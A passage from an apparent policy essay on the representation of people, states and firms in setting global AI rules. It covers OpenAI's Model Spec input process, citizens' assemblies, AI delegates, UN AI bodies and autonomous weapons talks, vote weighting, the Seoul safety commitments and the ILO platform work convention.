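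OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. An AI model suggested new wording and kept whatever brought the rankings closer together. A researcher also read the participants' reasons and drafted changes by hand. This second method caught subtler points, such as how to treat indirect hints of suicide. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

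About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has 4% of the world's people. All participants had to read English, although they could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI chose the requests, wrote or generated the replies, and decided which suggestions to accept. It acknowledges most of these limits, and also that such an automated process may not offer enough legitimacy.

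For a global AI specification, the ranking of rules in OpenAI's Model Spec matters more than the size of OpenAI's sample. OpenAI wrote that the higher a rule ranked, the less likely the company was to change it, and the highest-ranked rules are the most like safety requirements. Participants also judged each reply separately, without weighing one principle against another, whereas setting a limit on injuries from a power grid requires weighing safety against cost.

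Other companies, including Meta, have taken part in a forum at Stanford on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to organizers quoted by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, more firms were joining for a second forum in 2026.

### Calls for a world assembly on AI

As of December 2026, no assembly drawn by lot from the whole world appears to have met on AI. The most ambitious plan came from the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, which the French organization Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched in Paris in February 2025. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*, the coalition wanted to poll 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries in 2025 and 2026, after giving them time to learn and talk. It doesn't seem to have published any results, but it did hold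 an assembly of about 70 students in Paris.

The coalition wanted each country's participants to mirror that country's population, which would not necessarily make the whole group representative of the world. If it gave 100 countries 100 seats each, an Estonian would be about a thousand times as likely as an Indian to take part.

In July 2026, as the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Davies and three co-authors called for a permanent place for public deliberation in such talks. Their paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes that governments create "docking points", where officials would have to hear and consider the conclusions of assemblies around the world.

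In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, the game from Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA. To slow down together, labs and governments need a way to verify what their rivals are doing and a witness they all believe. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 can't fully provide this, since the labs would hire them and define the thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and the governments.

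This is a good argument about who should set the thresholds, but a weaker one about verification. A hundred citizens can't inspect a data centre, so a suspicious government would still have to trust the experts who inspect it for them. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes work that suits assemblies better. They could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. For the power grid, they could choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 and leave the proof to engineers.

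### Delegates trained on their principals

Sortition leaves out almost everybody. An *AI delegate* would speak for one particular person, its principal, so all eight billion people could take part without attending anything. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which every citizen has a software agent that votes on their behalf. Such an agent would do more than Dalrymple's elicitors, which help people put their wishes into words, because it would also answer questions its principal had never considered.

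The simplest delegate is a language model whose instructions describe the age, sex, country and so on of the person it represents. A better one also has the transcript of an interview with the person, or their answers to earlier surveys. Developers can also *fine-tune* the model, adjusting its internal settings using many examples of real people's choices until it reproduces them. To test a delegate, researchers withhold some of the person's answers and count how many it predicts correctly.

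Hidalgo, Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and Umberto Grandi tested AI delegates in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024). They fine-tuned models on Brazilians' preferences among 67 policy proposals from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted between 69% and 76% of the choices left out of their training, and were more accurate for liberals and people with a university education. When fewer than about 30 to 40% of the participants had answered, adding the models' predictions to the real answers gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the real answers alone.

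For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to answer a long-running national survey as that person would. It matched about 69% of their answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81% of their own earlier answers, so the AI delegates matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own. Delegates given only a person's demographic details reached about 71% on this measure.

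A broader test was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 experiments on Americans and on delegates built from detailed data about the same people. Across 164 measurements, the correlation between a person's answer and their delegate's was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The delegates' answers also varied less than real people's and were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated and politically moderate.

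Models in late 2026 are much stronger than those in these experiments and may predict better, but part of the error comes from people changing their minds, and part from how little a model knows about someone who rarely goes online. All three experiments took place in a single country. When Esin Durmus and colleagues compared a language model's answers with international surveys in 2023, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the model to answer like someone from another country helped, but sometimes produced stereotypes.

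Delegates that are right 69% of the time could be good enough for a vote if their mistakes fell evenly on both sides. Suppose 55% of people want the stricter limit on the grid. With even mistakes, the stricter limit would win with about 52% of the delegates' votes. But suppose the delegates are right for 80% of the people who want the looser limit and only 60% of those who want the stricter one, which is still 69% overall. The stricter limit then gets 0.6 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 42% of the votes and loses. A random sample of 1,000 real people would pick the wrong winner less than once in a thousand draws.

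Delegates that give typical answers might harm bargaining even more than voting, because they would tend to overlook people with unusual interests, such as the fisherman at the reservoir. If his delegate reasoned that most people in the valley want water for their fields, it would ask for plan X, and nobody would represent his interest in the river.

Researchers could check AI delegates against the answers of a sample of real people. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, has described plans to use Global Dialogues to test how well "digital twins" predict the answers of particular groups. The plan is sensible, but the test would be weakest for old and rural people, because few of them take part in Global Dialogues.

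In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize simulations that replace people's own participation. People sometimes change their views when they hear a neighbour's reasons, and an AI delegate working from last year's interview would not reflect the change. Delegates are easier to defend if they only read a long specification, suggest a vote and wait for the people they represent to confirm it. Turnout would then be a problem again, since most people may never reply.

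### Who authorized them?

The hosts and a computer program chose the members of the Global Assembly, whereas voters choose a member of parliament and can remove her. As Curato and colleagues put it, the Assembly's members "represented only themselves". The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a stronger version of this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). An assembly's members resemble the public at first, but after weeks of learning and arguing, their opinions may be quite different from everyone else's. People who weren't there would have to defer blindly to those who were. A farmer in Bihar whose grid runs at the looser limit would hear that 178 Indians had taken part in the decision, but he couldn't question them or vote them out.

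Voters don't choose the people who are picked by lot, but nobody powerful does either. Ministers depend on their parties and a firm's lobbyists on their employer, while people picked by lot owe their seats to no one and have no election to worry about. They are easier to bribe after the draw, however, because a few dozen of them might be enough to swing a close vote among 1,000. The organizers would have to protect them as courts protect jurors.

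The organizers hold much of the power. The Global Assembly published its data and code, so anyone can check the lottery, but there is no comparable check on whether the nine experts picked a fair question. OpenAI controlled both the sample and the questions. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay in Noema, suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to run a global deliberation. It concedes that the result would have "limited legitimacy", but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this instead of starting again. This comparison is too generous to the companies, because women could campaign to change a constitution, while OpenAI's participants have no procedure for amending the Model Spec.

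It is also unclear whether assemblies persuade the people outside them. The political scientist Yanina Welp argues in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism* (2026) that they don't restore trust. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on sortition and deliberation, and should study the lasting publics that democracy depends on. An assembly disbands after a few weeks, whereas a trade union or a political party can still complain years later that the grid is breaking its limit.

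Ireland used a referendum to supply the authority that a random sample lacks. In 2017 its Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge, recommended that the country legalize abortion, and the following year about 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. There is no world electorate to ratify an assembly's limit on AI, so for now only governments could turn it into binding law.

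## One state, one vote: the United Nations on AI and autonomous weapons

Governments already discuss AI at the UN in two processes with different decision rules. The General Assembly deals with civilian AI, and each of its 193 members has one vote. A conference in Geneva deals with weapons that choose their own targets, and a single objection can stop a decision there.

### Forty experts for 193 states

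In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews the research once a year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both to non-military AI.

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their governments. The Secretary-General publishes an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. Governments may nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration". There were more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

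The Assembly set no regional quotas. It asked for geographic and gender balance, allowed at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The resulting panel covers all five UN regions. But the cap on nationalities, like the Assembly's own voting rule, takes no account of population. India, with 18% of the world's people, could have at most 5% of the seats, while IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists a nominee from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 inhabitants.

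The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so no government had to go on record. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States demanded a vote on a different resolution that morning and was the only country to oppose it. Six months later, when the 40 names came up for appointment, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members didn't vote.

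The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, who it said had links to a state-owned bank. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, the Inquirer reported.

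The two countries that voted against have about 4% of the world's people, but one of them, the United States, has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. China has another 15%. These figures come from the panel's first report, as described in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Assembly could appoint 40 scientists without American consent, but its resolutions don't bind members, so it could not have imposed a limit on American AI systems in the same way.

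The panel could not have proposed such a limit anyway, because the Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicize the evidence. The panel might estimate how often an AI-run power grid would injure someone, but it would leave others to decide whether the limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

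### What the July meeting produced

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At least 30 UN members therefore sent no delegation, although attending did not commit them to anything.

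The main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI holds promise, but countries must weigh it against the risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit; human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These points are hard to dispute, and an inspector could not test an AI system against any of them.

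In six months of consultations beforehand, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computers, data and trained people. Most other groups ranked safety first. So the choice of who drafts a global AI specification may affect its content as well as how acceptable it looks.

The organizations that sent submissions chose to take part and had staff to write them, so they aren't a representative sample of the public. Ranking safety second also doesn't mean opposing it. A minister in a country with few data centres may reasonably think her citizens would gain more from access to AI than from rules about systems they can't use.

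The next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Before then, the co-chairs are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which would be the closest this process has come to a negotiation. The Assembly has not yet arranged any later sessions.

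Governments that want more influence than one vote in 193 can also meet elsewhere. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to base in Shanghai. By then Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that the Chinese organization had no Western signatories and few African ones, and questioned what the American initiative had to offer.

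### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2014 its parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human intervening. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it after each round. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

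The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organizations, including the European Union, speak, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). A party can therefore use its veto in disputes over who else may speak.

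Most states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted it within a year. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the changes to the proposal in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026):

| When | What states would do | What they would aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
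| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Most of these meetings took place behind closed doors, so part of this account relies on what delegates told reporters. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized "negotiations" of any kind. Nobody seems to have known what "framework protocol" meant, since the convention is already a framework with five protocols.

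The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julian Thöni, was more positive. He said the parties had agreed to start work on an international instrument over the next two years, which should establish which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He and Løvold were describing the same result. States now have a drafting process with a timetable, but any one of them can still block a binding rule.

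### How a seat becomes a veto

In UN practice, consensus means that no party formally objects. A government that dislikes a text, or has no opinion about it, can let it pass, but a single objection blocks it. If each of 128 parties had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, and each decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. Under majority voting, the same proposal would be almost certain to pass.

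Consensus also favours whichever party is most comfortable without an agreement. Suppose five countries share the AI-run power grid, and the yearly limits on injuries they would like are 1 in a million, 1 in 300,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If they vote on the options in pairs, 1 in 100,000 wins, because three of the five prefer it to anything stricter and three prefer it to anything looser. If they need consensus, and the grid runs without any limit until they reach it, the fifth country can hold out for something near 1 in 1,000. It might accept a slightly stricter limit to avoid having none, but it has no reason to go much further.

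If instead no AI system could run the grid until all five countries had agreed on a limit, the country that wanted 1 in a million would have the strong position, provided it was happy to keep human operators. Anyone who wants a strict global AI specification should therefore care as much about what happens without an agreement as about who votes. In Geneva, autonomous weapons remain subject only to existing law if there is no agreement, which suits the states that have the technology.

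A good argument for consensus is that a rule is of little use if the countries it matters for don't join. In 1995 the parties to the weapons convention agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all later accepted the ban. A majority could have written that protocol without those three countries, but the ban would have meant much less.

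The Arms Trade Treaty is an example of states switching from consensus to majority voting. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia and India abstained and have not joined the treaty, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same thing. The campaign Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states, or 84% of the Assembly, backed a resolution on the subject (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Løvold thinks that states serious about protecting people will have to leave the convention and pursue a treaty elsewhere. They would probably get a stronger text, but the countries that have the weapons would probably not sign it.

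### Majorities of states and majorities of people

A majority of states can represent a small share of the world's people. By the UN's population estimates for 2025, the 97 smallest members, enough for a majority if everyone votes, together have about 283 million inhabitants, or 3.4% of humanity. The 129 smallest, enough for the two-thirds majority that the Assembly requires on important questions such as peace and security, have about 719 million, or 8.7%. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have 51% of the world's people and 3.6% of the votes.

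Abstentions and absences further reduce the number of votes needed, because the Assembly counts only votes for and against. When it appointed the AI panel, 60 votes to 59 would have been enough.

The 97 smallest states have never voted as a bloc and are unlikely to, since they include countries as different as Israel, Switzerland, Turkmenistan, Nicaragua and Tuvalu. Real majorities usually include several very large countries, and the 117 governments that approved the panel included China's. But the rule does permit a majority made up of only the smallest states, and a large country about to lose its AI industry because of such a vote would certainly cite these numbers.

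### What states can do

The most practical reason to represent states is that they can enforce what they agree to. They can also make long-term commitments, because a treaty normally still binds a state after its ministers change.

This argument applies more strongly to some states than to others. If the United States and China really have nine-tenths of the relevant computing power, a state like Tuvalu will have little to inspect. Smaller states can refuse to let an unsafe system be sold on their territory, and a few have special leverage, such as the Netherlands, the home of ASML and its chip-making machines. An argument from enforcement alone would give countries with more computing power or leverage a larger say, rather than giving every country one vote.

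Procedures for representing states also already exist. The UN has a settled list of members, checks their delegates' credentials and has rules for what happens when members disagree. It takes away the vote of a member that falls two years behind with its dues. Setting up a worldwide register of individuals would take far longer than using these procedures, as World ID's slow progress suggests.

One party can control several votes even when only states can vote. In 1945 Stalin obtained separate UN seats for Ukraine and Belarus, both parts of the Soviet Union, and Moscow in effect controlled three votes until 1991. But inventing a state is far harder and more noticeable than inventing a person online.

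The moral argument for equal votes rests on *sovereign equality*, the principle in the UN Charter that every state has the same legal standing, however small or poor. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and a small republic as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. A vote may be the only way for countries without armies or AI companies to make larger ones listen.

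The UN's work on AI includes some of what developing countries wanted. Speaking for a large bloc of them in 2025, Iraq's delegate demanded "full inclusion" in AI governance and called capacity-building a priority. One co-chair of every Dialogue and of the panel must come from a developing country, and capacity-building is one of the Dialogue's set topics. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, more than one participant saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape the direction of AI governance. In an assembly weighted by population, a country as small as Saint Kitts and Nevis would have had no realistic chance of becoming a chair.

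Vattel's comparison of small and large states to a dwarf and a giant is weaker than it sounds. A dwarf counts as much as a giant because he can suffer and hope like anyone else, but a republic can do so only through its citizens. If individuals come first, as Pogge argued, sovereign equality needs a different defence, as a way to protect people who would otherwise be ignored. An equal vote can protect a small country's inhabitants from larger countries, but not from their own government.

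### People whom governments don't represent

Many governments don't answer to their people. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, with 72% of the world's people living in autocracies. In its 2026 report, autocracies again slightly outnumber democracies and have nearly three-quarters of the world's people.

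Most of these governments hold elections. In 2024, V-Dem classed 56 of the 91 autocracies as "electoral autocracies", where several parties compete but not on fair terms, and the other 35 as closed autocracies, without meaningful elections for the top office. V-Dem counts India among the electoral autocracies, a label its government disputes. If India were not counted as an autocracy, the share of the world's population living in autocracies would drop from 72% to about 54%.

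When a dictator casts his country's vote, how well he represents his citizens depends on the rule under discussion. Like a prime minister, he doesn't want the power grid to electrocute his workers, and he may bargain quite competently for a strict safety limit. But if a global AI specification were to forbid systems that pick out protesters from camera footage, his interests would be directly opposed to his citizens'.

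Even a fairly elected government has only one vote for everyone it represents, and a minority that loses at home has nobody to speak for it abroad. The roughly 30 million or more Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and their concerns reach the Assembly only if one of those governments raises them. Stateless people have no government responsible for representing them. The UN refugee agency reports about 4.4 million people who are stateless or of undetermined nationality, and it believes the true number is much higher.

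People who live abroad are often only partly represented. The UN estimated that 304 million people lived outside their country of birth in 2024, more than the combined population of the 97 smallest member states. Some can vote in both countries and others in neither. If their host country adopts a loose AI safety limit for its power grid, the migrants who repair the lines will face the risk, while a government they didn't elect does the negotiating.

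Taiwan has had no seat at the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly recognized the government in Beijing as China's only representative. Its population of about 23 million is larger than that of 133 UN members, and it makes most of the world's most advanced chips. If the UN wrote an AI specification without Taiwan, it would exclude one of the few places with the power to enforce that specification.

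Defenders of state representation reply that every alternative also depends on states. The World project can scan eyes only where regulators allow it, and Ireland's citizens' assembly needed a referendum to change the law. Governments would have to permit a worldwide vote on AI and then enforce the result.

The reply is correct about enforcement, but it doesn't follow that governments should write the rules alone. Courts enforce contracts they didn't help draft. A parliament could ratify an AI specification that a random sample of humanity had deliberated over, or that negotiators had drafted with unions and charities taking part. But governments are less likely to enforce a text they had no hand in, and nobody can force a powerful government to do so. This is a good reason to give states a decisive role at the end of the process, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone else from the beginning.

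### Weighting the votes

States could remain the parties but have votes of different weights. The obvious method is to weight votes by population, which would give India about 1,089 times the weight of Estonia. But the seven largest countries could then outvote all the others combined, and Estonia's vote would have little effect.

In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed weighting by the square root of population instead. He wanted every citizen to have an equal chance of affecting the final decision, and he noticed that a citizen's influence over her own country's position shrinks as the country grows. Suppose a country decides how to vote by referendum. One citizen's vote matters only if everyone else splits evenly. If N people vote and each is as likely to say yes as no, independently of the others, the probability of an even split is about

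$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

If all inhabitants voted, this would be about 1 in 1,450 for an Estonian and 1 in 48,000 for an Indian. An Estonian is therefore 33 times as likely to decide her country's position. To make up for it, India needs 33 times Estonia's influence in the Assembly, and 33 is the square root of 1,089. (A state's influence isn't exactly proportional to its weight, but it comes close when there are many states and none is dominant.)

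| Rule | India's share of votes | Estonia's share | 97 smallest states together | 7 largest states together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50.3% | 3.6% |
| Square root of population | 4.6% | 0.14% | 17% | 19% |
| Population | 18% | 0.016% | 3.4% | 51% |

Square-root weights have the advantage that neither the small states nor the giants could win on their own. But Penrose's formula assumes that people vote independently and at random, as if tossing coins. People in the same country read the same news and follow the same parties, so a large electorate doesn't split nearly as evenly as the formula implies. In 2004 Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi checked this against real election results and found that margins depend little on the size of the electorate. If so, one vote's chance of being decisive falls roughly in proportion to population, and weights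 proportional to population would be fairer. Under any weights, voters have no influence if their government ignores them.

The square-root rule would also reward countries for splitting up. If a country divided into four equal parts that kept voting together, each part would have half the original weight, so their combined weight would double. It would quadruple under one state, one vote and stay the same under population weighting. Stalin's manoeuvre would still have increased Soviet voting weight under the square-root rule, but by less.

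The European Union uses a different compromise. Its governments can pass most laws if 55% of the member states agree and those states contain at least 65% of the population. Poland campaigned for Penrose's square root rule in 2007 and lost. With a double majority at the UN, neither the 97 smallest states nor the seven largest could decide alone. But India and China have slightly more than 35% of the members' combined population, so with the EU's threshold those two could block anything together.

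To introduce any such system in the General Assembly, states would have to amend the UN Charter, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The 65 smallest states, which have less than 1% of the world's people, could block an amendment, and so could the United States alone. A new AI treaty could have its own voting rule, but its founders would first have to agree on that rule, and votes under the treaty would not bind states that chose not to join.

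## Firms as parties: the Seoul commitments and the ILO's rules on platform work

Governments can enforce rules about AI, but companies write the documents that now determine how AI systems behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Both documents apply in nearly every country where people use the products, without any treaty.

Companies also have most of the knowledge that an inspector would need. The developer of a power-grid controller has the trained model, the records of failed tests and a list of the shortcuts its engineers took in modelling the lines. A government that sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 without consulting the developer may not know whether any controller can meet it. This is a good reason to listen to firms but a weaker reason to give them votes, because a government can demand the information, as aviation regulators do.

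Firms have taken part in international rule-making in two different ways. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies signed promises in their own names. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, employers' delegates vote on treaties alongside governments and unions. In June 2026 they voted on a treaty regulating the software that manages gig workers.

### The Seoul commitments

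Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted. According to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, the companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't mitigate. Each company would set its own thresholds for "intolerable" risk, with advice from trusted outsiders such as its home government. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

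The signatories listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The Technology Innovation Institute is not really a firm, since it belongs to a research council run by Abu Dhabi's government. By February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had added more names, for a total of 20.

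The two host governments announced the list of signatories, and no published rule determined who could be on it. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was still not on the list a month later. Nobody signed on behalf of the people who use the models or might be harmed by them.

This informality had advantages. The Chinese firm Zhipu.ai signed the same text as OpenAI, although China's government did not sign the ministers' statement at the same summit. The promises also took effect at once, because no parliament had to ratify them.

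The weakness is that each company chose its own thresholds. If the commitments covered power grid controllers, one company selling them could treat a yearly injury risk above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable, while another set the limit at 1 in a million. A controller with a risk of 1 in 25,000 would then be acceptable at the first company and forbidden at the second, though both would be honoring their commitments.

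### Did the companies comply?

There were doubts about the Seoul commitments from the start. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

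*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 of the 20 signatories against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated a numerical risk tolerance or the level of capability at which the company would pause development, which makes it difficult to show that a company has crossed its own threshold. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

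The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, graded seven developers in July 2025 and gave none better than a C+. Only three reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments, and no court or committee had the job of deciding who was right.

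Competition also weakens promises of this kind. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its own safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. That is understandable, since a company that holds back alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, but it lets the least careful company influence everyone else's thresholds.

The Seoul commitments gave legislators reason to be confident that companies could publish safety frameworks and follow them, because several had already agreed to do so voluntarily. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires this of the largest developers, with fines for those who don't comply.

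### Two governments, one employer, one worker

The ILO has 187 member states, and each sends four voting delegates to its annual conference in Geneva: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, so a country's employer and worker delegates can vote against each other. Adopting a convention, the ILO's name for a treaty, takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate voted and all the employers opposed a convention, they would still need about 32 governments to join them to block it.

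Governments nominate all four delegates, but must choose the employer and the worker in agreement with the country's most representative organizations. Ireland's employer delegate in 2026 came from the business federation Ibec, and its worker delegate came from the Irish Congress of Trade Unions. Joyce (2026), *Report on the International Labour Conference 2026*, is the Congress representative's account of the conference. If a government sends an employer but no worker, the employer may speak but not vote. A credentials committee hears complaints about delegations. In 2026 it dealt with questions about the delegation from Belarus, where dozens of union leaders are in prison, according to the global union federation IndustriALL.

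These safeguards address a problem left open at Seoul by giving someone other than the host government a say in who represents business. They don't give individual companies a seat. Uber would have to persuade a national business federation to argue its case, which also represents shops, factories and taxi firms that may compete with Uber.

### From a walkout to a treaty

The ILO began working on a standard for *platform work*, in which an app or website distributes jobs such as deliveries, taxi rides or data labelling. Jeffrey Vogt of the Solidarity Center, a labour-rights organization, recalls that a meeting of experts in October 2022 ended without conclusions after strong opposition from employers and a late-night walkout. In 2023 the ILO's governing body decided to negotiate a standard despite the employers' objections.

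Employers then argued for a recommendation, which is not binding. *The battle at the ILO for platform workers’ rights* (Thomas, 2025) cites an ILO survey in which 91% of employers favoured a recommendation, compared with 33% of governments and 3% of unions.

At the June 2025 conference, the drafting committee voted 1,480 to 1,064 for a binding convention supplemented by a recommendation, according to CICOPA's *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making?* (2025). The totals exceed the number of delegates because ILO committees multiply votes so that governments, employers and workers each have the same total. Governments therefore decide the outcome when employers and workers oppose each other.

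After losing on the form of the rules, employers concentrated on their content. *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025), by the World Employment Confederation, which represents employment agencies, reports that they welcomed a convention limited to principles because it would be easier to adapt to national conditions, and resisted a procedure for revising it frequently. By the end of the session, the committee had covered only about 15% of the text.

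The International Trade Union Confederation, or ITUC (2025), wanted far more detail. It proposed that a public authority have the power to approve a platform's automated systems before use, unless a collective agreement already covered them, and have access to the source code. It also wanted a quick way to amend the treaty as technology changed. Delegates in 2025 discussed giving workers' representatives the source code. According to *Can the new ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, a Bot Populi article by a union official, this made American employers so angry that they urged their government to stay in the ILO just to oppose it.

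In June 2026 negotiators had hundreds of amendments to consider, and on the last day they worked until six in the morning. Anousha P., in *Global Platform Worker Power at the International Labour Conference*, accuses the employers of stalling. She helped platform workers attend, including a data labeller from Kenya. The workers could describe their experiences at meetings of the workers' group, but only one person could speak for the group in the negotiations. Campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch submitted comments but had no vote.

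The employers' and workers' spokespersons settled the most disputed articles in private, with the committee's chair present. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side, writes in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)* (2026) that these included two of the three articles on automated systems. Governments did not see the result until it was nearly finished. In the European Union's *ILC114* (2026), the EU's member states called it "unacceptable" that they had received the deal as a "fait accompli", although they would have to ratify the treaty and carry it out.

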